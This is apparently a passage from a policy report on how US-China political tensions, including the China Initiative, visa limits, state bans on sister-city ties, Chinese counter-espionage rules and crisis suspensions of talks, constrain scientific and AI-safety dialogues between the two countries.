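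Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Frightened scientists had more reason to respond, so the true shares may be lower. There was also no earlier round to compare the results with. Still, the survey shows that fear extended far beyond the two dozen people whom prosecutors charged.

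The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, began its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined publication records and found that, after the inquiries began, researchers who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences and their publications had less impact. It also reports interviews with 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with China or planned to. Nearly all felt affected and were reluctant to start or continue projects there, although no law forbade them to. NIH had suspended two interviewees' funding for several years.

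NIH asked universities about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs by early 2023, *Science* magazine reported. NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

### Visas and exchange programmes

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had links to the Communist Party or studied critical subjects. Two weeks later President Trump said Chinese students would still be welcome as part of a trade deal, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. Mass revocations do not seem to have happened. But a Chinese student choosing a doctoral programme that June could not know whether she would be able to finish it in the United States, and universities in other countries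 could offer more certainty.

A narrower restriction has lasted longer. In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that help the Chinese military acquire civilian technology. President Biden kept the order, which has no expiry date. It gives consular officers wide discretion over computer scientists, because several of China's best engineering universities do military research.

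The US government has also cut programmes that sent Americans to China. In 2020 Trump ended the Fulbright exchange with mainland China and Hong Kong, and the Peace Corps closed its China programme. Biden restored neither. The Kissinger Institute at the Wilson Center in Washington had brought American and Chinese scholars together. In March 2025 Trump ordered the centre to shrink to the minimum required by law, and most of its staff had to stop work within weeks. Private foundations, which fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, can replace some of the lost money, but they are less likely to pay for thousands of young people to learn Chinese.

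### State laws against Chinese sister cities

American state legislators introduced at least 240 anti-China proposals in 2025, according to an Associated Press count carried by Fortune. Most concerned purchases and investments, but some targeted sister cities. At least four states have passed restrictions that still apply in December 2026.

| State | New ties with Chinese cities | Existing ties | Date |
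|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Barred | Unclear | In effect from 1 July 2024 |
| Arkansas | Barred | Must end | Signed 21 April 2025 |
| Texas | Barred | Had to end by 1 October 2025 | In effect from 1 September 2025 |
| Florida | Barred | Must end | In effect from 1 July 2026 |

The Arkansas entry is based on the summary in BillTrack50's *To Amend Various Laws Concerning Actions Related To Certain Foreign Entities* (2025). The act also requires public colleges to close Confucius Institutes, which are language centres sponsored by the Chinese government.

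In Texas, Fort Worth had to leave a partnership with Guiyang that dated from 2011. Austin lost its partnership of nearly three decades with Xishuangbanna, in China's far south, McLeod and Thompson (2025) reported in *Northwest Austin Edition*. The state's ban on such partnerships has no end date in the text of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 128*, although KERA News' *Gov. Abbott poised to ban Fort Worth Sister Cities relationship with China* (2025) said it would expire in January 2027 unless legislators renewed it. Only the section that ordered cities to withdraw by October 2025 expires then.

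The Texas ban covers only agreements that the national membership organisation for sister cities recognises, and it binds only public bodies. A city could apparently keep an unrecognised friendship agreement, and volunteers in Fort Worth could still invite students from Guiyang without the city's help. Few mayors will want to test these limits in court, particularly since the same law encourages them to form ties with Taiwan.

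Indiana legislators put their sister-city ban into a bill about property taxes. The ban stops local governments from "entering into" agreements but does not mention existing ones, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Legislature bans sister-city agreements with ‘foreign adversaries’* points out. Mitch Gore, the Democrat who first proposed the ban, said he had meant it to end existing agreements too, but a lobbyist for the state's cities thought it would not affect them. Indiana communities then had 19 Chinese sister cities, some of them dormant. The state's own partnership with Zhejiang province was exempt. That is hard to explain if the purpose was security, because a governor has more power than a mayor.

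Governor Ron DeSantis signed Florida's law ending sister-city programmes with China on 8 May 2026, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs foreign influence restrictions targeting countries of concern* (2026). DPA's *Dark money group backed law ending China sister-cities programmes* (2026) reported that eight Florida cities had Chinese partners, but most of the programmes had been dormant since the pandemic. Orlando's 40-year-old tie with Guilin had produced little activity in recent years. The immediate loss of contact was therefore small, but a later mayor who wanted to revive the tie would first have to get the law changed.

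State Armor, a Texas group that campaigns for such laws, spent between $60,000 and $219,000 on lobbying in Florida from 2023 to 2025. Jenna Persons-Mulicka, the bill's sponsor, said she wrote the bill herself after consulting the group's research. Organised lobbying helps explain why similar bills appeared in several states, but it does not show whether the danger is real.

Congress has considered a milder measure, the Sister City Transparency Act, which would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, study how foreign governments could exploit sister-city ties and how American cities guard against it. Several Republican senators, including Rubio, introduced the act in April 2023, according to Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Exposes Chinese Partnerships Across USA* (2023). Marsha Blackburn and Thom Tillis reintroduced it in the Senate in 2025, and Representative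 Chip Roy introduced a House version on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. The July copy of BillTrack50's *Sister City Transparency Act* (2026) listed the House bill as still in committee. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### The security case

American intelligence officials worry more about Chinese influence on local leaders than about secrets in city halls, because a mayor can lobby Washington and may later run for Congress. In October 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo withdrew the United States from a 2011 agreement that set up a forum for American governors and Chinese provincial leaders. He said the Chinese friendship association, which also oversees sister-city ties, had tried to "directly and malignly influence" state and local leaders.

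In July 2022 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the federal office that coordinates defences against foreign spying, warned state and local leaders that Beijing used local relationships to press for friendlier national policies. It said Beijing cultivated politicians early in their careers and used trade and investment to reward or punish them. The danger lies in hidden sponsorship and in favours that depend on taking a political position. Early friendship alone cannot be the objection, since supporters of exchanges also hope that young visitors will remember their hosts when they gain power.

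There is good evidence that Chinese officials approach American state politicians for political support, and they can do so without a sister-city agreement. In early 2020 the Chinese consulate in Chicago emailed Roger Roth, the president of Wisconsin's state senate, a draft resolution praising China's response to the coronavirus and asked him to introduce it. He refused and made the request public.

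The case most relevant to expert dialogues is that of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. In 2017 he helped arrange for an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The hosts paid the engineer's expenses, and the invitation would have looked to him much like one to an ordinary academic exchange. Xu, who used a false name and claimed to represent a science association, later asked him for technical information about the company's engines. In November 2021 an American jury convicted Xu of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

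In October 2025, Yaoning Sun, a Californian, pleaded guilty to acting as an agent of the Chinese government without notifying the US attorney general. He had managed the campaign of a candidate who won a seat on a city council near Los Angeles in 2022.

Neither conviction involved a sister city. Brenda Frinks, who represents Sister Cities International in Florida, told DPA she knew of no bad actors in the state's programmes. State senator Carlos Guillermo Smith said the bill was not based on "known threats". These statements weaken the claim that spies use sister cities, but not the concern about influence. Paying for a banquet and then asking for a favourable statement is usually legal, so court records would not show how often it happens.

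Fort Worth council member Michael Crain, who once worked at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the city's programme as transparent, locally managed and devoted to education and culture. Kippen de Alba Chu, who runs the city's sister-city organisation, pointed out that the embassy vets visiting students and doubted that known spies would get visas. Vetting helps keep out known spies, but it would not stop an accredited Chinese official from openly asking a mayor to avoid a Taiwanese delegation.

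Other local leaders think the risk is worth taking. Jim Brainard, a former mayor of Carmel, Indiana, called a congressman's demand that the city drop its Chinese partner "immature and impractical". The South China Morning Post reported that Mary Ferdon, the mayor of Columbus, Indiana, also supported her city's tie with Xiangyang. Both can judge the benefits to their cities better than a federal official can, though they are less able to find out what Chinese intelligence officers are doing.

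Beijing presents the restrictions as American hostility. In January 2024, Ambassador Xie Feng complained that US border officers were turning back dozens of Chinese people with valid visas every month, including students. Kimmel reports that Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Chinese officials rarely discuss in public why an association in the Communist Party's influence network should run sister-city relationships.

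### What disclosure could do

A ban on sister-city agreements does not stop most of the approaches just described. A consulate can still email a state senator, and an association can still pay for a mayor's flight. A disclosure rule could cover both by requiring state and local officials to publish who invited them abroad, who paid, whom they met, and any statement their hosts asked them to make or sign. Journalists and voters could then see whether a mayor had changed her position on Taiwan after a free trip.

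Roy's bill would collect part of this information. According to *Rep. Roy Introduces The Sister City Transparency Act to Safeguard American Cities* (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, 2026), the auditors would look for ways to make agreements, activities, funding and personnel more transparent. Four states passed laws without such a study. Roy already believes the party exploits these ties, but independent auditors might find that most are harmless or inactive.

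Florida chose both approaches. Its law requires the state to publish a list of all sister-city ties and foreign consulates every quarter, according to the summary in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/HB 905*. But once the ban ends the Chinese ties, the list will not cover any informal contact that continues. Persons-Mulicka's bill originally included a register of foreign agents, which might have revealed some of that contact. Legislators removed the register and other provisions after companies including Lenovo and Hewlett Packard objected.

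A disclosure law can help prosecutors even though someone who secretly works for a foreign government will not fill in a form honestly. They may be able to prove that a person hid the relationship when they cannot prove theft. Yaoning Sun's crime, for example, was failing to notify the attorney general of his work for a foreign government.

Organizers of AI dialogues could name the dialogues' funders and publish any government instructions that participants are free to reveal. This would ease some suspicion at home without disclosing who said what.

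### Chinese limits on contact

China's revised counter-espionage law, which took effect on 1 July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining that phrase. If an American at a dialogue asks a Shanghai engineer how many advanced chips her company uses, she might think the number harmless, but she cannot be sure that a security official would agree. The law also lets the authorities search electronic devices and stop people from leaving the country.

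In the spring before the law took effect, Chinese police raided several consultancies that gathered business information for foreign clients. Officials replied that every country has the right to protect its security and that law-abiding visitors have nothing to fear. Countries do have that right, and the United States prosecutes spies too, but the assurance to law-abiding visitors is hard to rely on when they cannot tell what the law forbids.

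An exit ban stops a person from leaving China, often during a criminal investigation or a business dispute, and some people learn of it only at the airport. In July 2025 it emerged that China had barred Chenyue Mao, a banker at the American company Wells Fargo, from leaving. China's foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case and had to cooperate with investigators. Wells Fargo suspended staff travel to China. China also prevented an American employee of the US Commerce Department from leaving after a family visit. Such bans affect a tiny share of visitors, but an AI company's lawyer may decide that a three-day conference in Shanghai is not worth the risk.

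In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States unless they had an urgent reason. Those who went had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. According to the newspaper, officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the United States' request in 2018, so the second fear had a precedent. Beijing has not published the instruction, and it is unclear who received it or whether it still applies.

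Some Chinese experts went abroad despite the advice. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined the London statement on AI safety in April 2026, and staff from Alibaba and Huawei took part in Singapore's scientific exchange the next month. American organisers who want to hear from people at Chinese companies should therefore probably hold their meetings somewhere other than San Francisco.

The party and state also control delegations in more routine ways. Professors at Chinese public universities generally need their employer's permission to attend meetings abroad, and many state employees have to hand in their passports between trips. A university can keep an outspoken researcher at home by not signing a form, and the American hosts may hear only that she had a scheduling conflict.

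Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador in Beijing, described similar pressure inside China. He told the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2024 that the authorities had interfered with 61 embassy events since the previous November, by telling Chinese citizens not to attend or intimidating those who did. He also said that nearly half the people chosen for American-funded exchanges over two years had withdrawn, citing pressure from officials, schools or employers. China's foreign ministry denied obstructing exchanges. Burns's count is specific enough to take seriously, although he had an interest in blaming Beijing and some people may have cited official pressure when they had other reasons.

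At that time China was also inviting 50,000 young Americans to visit. The two policies are consistent if Beijing welcomes exchanges it can arrange and distrusts those run by the American embassy. Washington similarly prefers contact it can monitor, though American universities and cities have had more freedom to arrange their own.

### What happens in a crisis

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change, drugs and cross-border crime. Climate talks resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. Senior military officers did not start talking again until after the presidents met near San Francisco in November 2023. Washington also withdraws from meetings. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed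 a trip to Beijing because of a Chinese balloon over the United States.

Governments suspend talks because it is an easy way to show anger. The talks often have nothing to do with the quarrel. Kimmel points to earlier suspensions after the Belgrade embassy bombing and after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. An official AI dialogue is likely to face the same risk in the next crisis over Taiwan. The planned incident channel might then go unanswered at the time when a malfunction would look most like an attack.

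Unofficial contact has been steadier. In China Focus, Li notes that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued through the pandemic, the trade war, the Taiwan crisis and two changes of American president. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI counted eight unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West in May 2024 and 12 by September 2026. The digital economy dialogue went ahead in Beijing in October 2025, less than three weeks after Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

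Li explains this resilience by comparing AI with climate change. Climate cooperation depended on presidents and their envoys, so it shrank when they withdrew their support. AI researchers had private money and did not need a diplomatic agreement to meet. A government also gains little publicity from cancelling a meeting few people have heard of.

But governments can still disrupt unofficial contact, especially by detaining people. In December 2018, nine days after Canada arrested Meng, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for the International Crisis Group, a private organisation that studies conflicts. China held him for more than 1,000 days on spying charges and released him within hours of Meng's release. Other scholars at foreign think tanks had reason to fear the same treatment, and some stopped travelling to China. Accusations of spying can also end contact.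 Those in the Cox Report helped end the weapons laboratories' joint work in 1999.

No organiser has publicly reported cancelling a US-China AI dialogue in 2025 or 2026 because of political pressure. Organisers of closed meetings may prefer not to announce a cancellation, and nobody has a list of the meetings they considered and abandoned. The effect on location is easier to see. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, added a second site in Mexico City to the 2025 conference in San Diego, partly because some researchers had trouble getting American visas. NeurIPS is not a policy dialogue, but many Chinese and American researchers meet there, and splitting it between two countries makes chance conversations between them less likely.

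The AI dialogues survived the Pelosi visit and the balloon incident, but no participant is known to have carried messages between the two governments after either event, as Norman Cousins did between Washington and Moscow. The dialogues kept people acquainted, and perhaps neither government wanted more from them.

### Pressure without a ban

Much of the pressure works by making people cautious. After the *Washington Post* described Brainard's trip to China, Congressman Jim Banks asked Carmel to leave its sister-city agreement and refuse similar trips. The new mayor, Sue Finkam, had no visits planned. She later withdrew the city from the US Heartland China Association, which had organised Brainard's trip, although the Indiana ban did not require her to.

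Universities have made similar decisions. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended a 20-year partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after the chairman of a House committee on China raised security concerns in a letter. No law required the university to do this. The committee had pointed to real cases, including Chinese students at Michigan who were charged with misleading investigators about a night-time visit to a military training site. But ending the whole partnership ended a means of contact for engineers who had done nothing wrong.

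Few people would risk a career for a single meeting, so some may decline to attend even when no official has told them to. An American who hopes to work at the Pentagon will have to list her foreign contacts when she applies for a security clearance, and she may not want to explain a weekend with Chinese weapons experts. A young researcher in Beijing may worry that attending would hurt his chances of promotion.

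In the United States, scientists of Chinese descent are often the best able to read Chinese research and to notice when an interpreter has missed the point. After the China Initiative, they also had the most reason to avoid unofficial dialogues with China. If they stay away, the American side is more likely to misunderstand what it hears.

When critics decline invitations or keep quiet, a dialogue can give a badly distorted picture of expert opinion. Suppose organisers invite 40 Chinese specialists, half of whom think their country's safety tests for AI are too weak. Criticising the tests abroad could cause trouble at home, so only four of the 20 critics accept, compared with 12 of the other 20. The Americans then meet 16 specialists, a quarter of them critics. If two of the four critics keep quiet, only an eighth of the Chinese participants say that the tests are weak, although half of those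 invited believe it. The Americans may then report that Chinese experts are satisfied with the tests.

Chinese participants can make a similar error. Americans who distrust Beijing are less likely to attend the talks, and those who still work in government may not be allowed to. The Chinese participants will therefore hear mostly from people who favour cooperation, and may overestimate how much Congress would accept. Franker discussion at the talks would not correct this, because the people whose views are missing did not attend.

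Funding can narrow the range further. Li says that unofficial AI work in the United States relies mainly on foundations committed to AI safety, while other donors and defence-related contracts pay for much of the research that reaches Congress. Foundations that want cooperation will tend to support people who think it is possible. Li wants Congress to treat the dialogues as a source of intelligence about China instead of a concession to it, and to make sure researchers do not lose funding for working with Chinese colleagues. This approach might bring in more American sceptics, but it would also give Chinese officials a new reason to suspect that questions about safety tests were espionage.

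Organisers can measure part of the distortion. They could record how many people they invited, how many declined and the reasons given, and publish the totals without names. They could also ask those who declined the same few questions, through an intermediary both sides trust. A Chinese engineer who cannot travel may still be able to say anonymously whether she thinks her company's tests would catch a dangerous model, though even that answer could put her at some risk under China's counter-espionage law.
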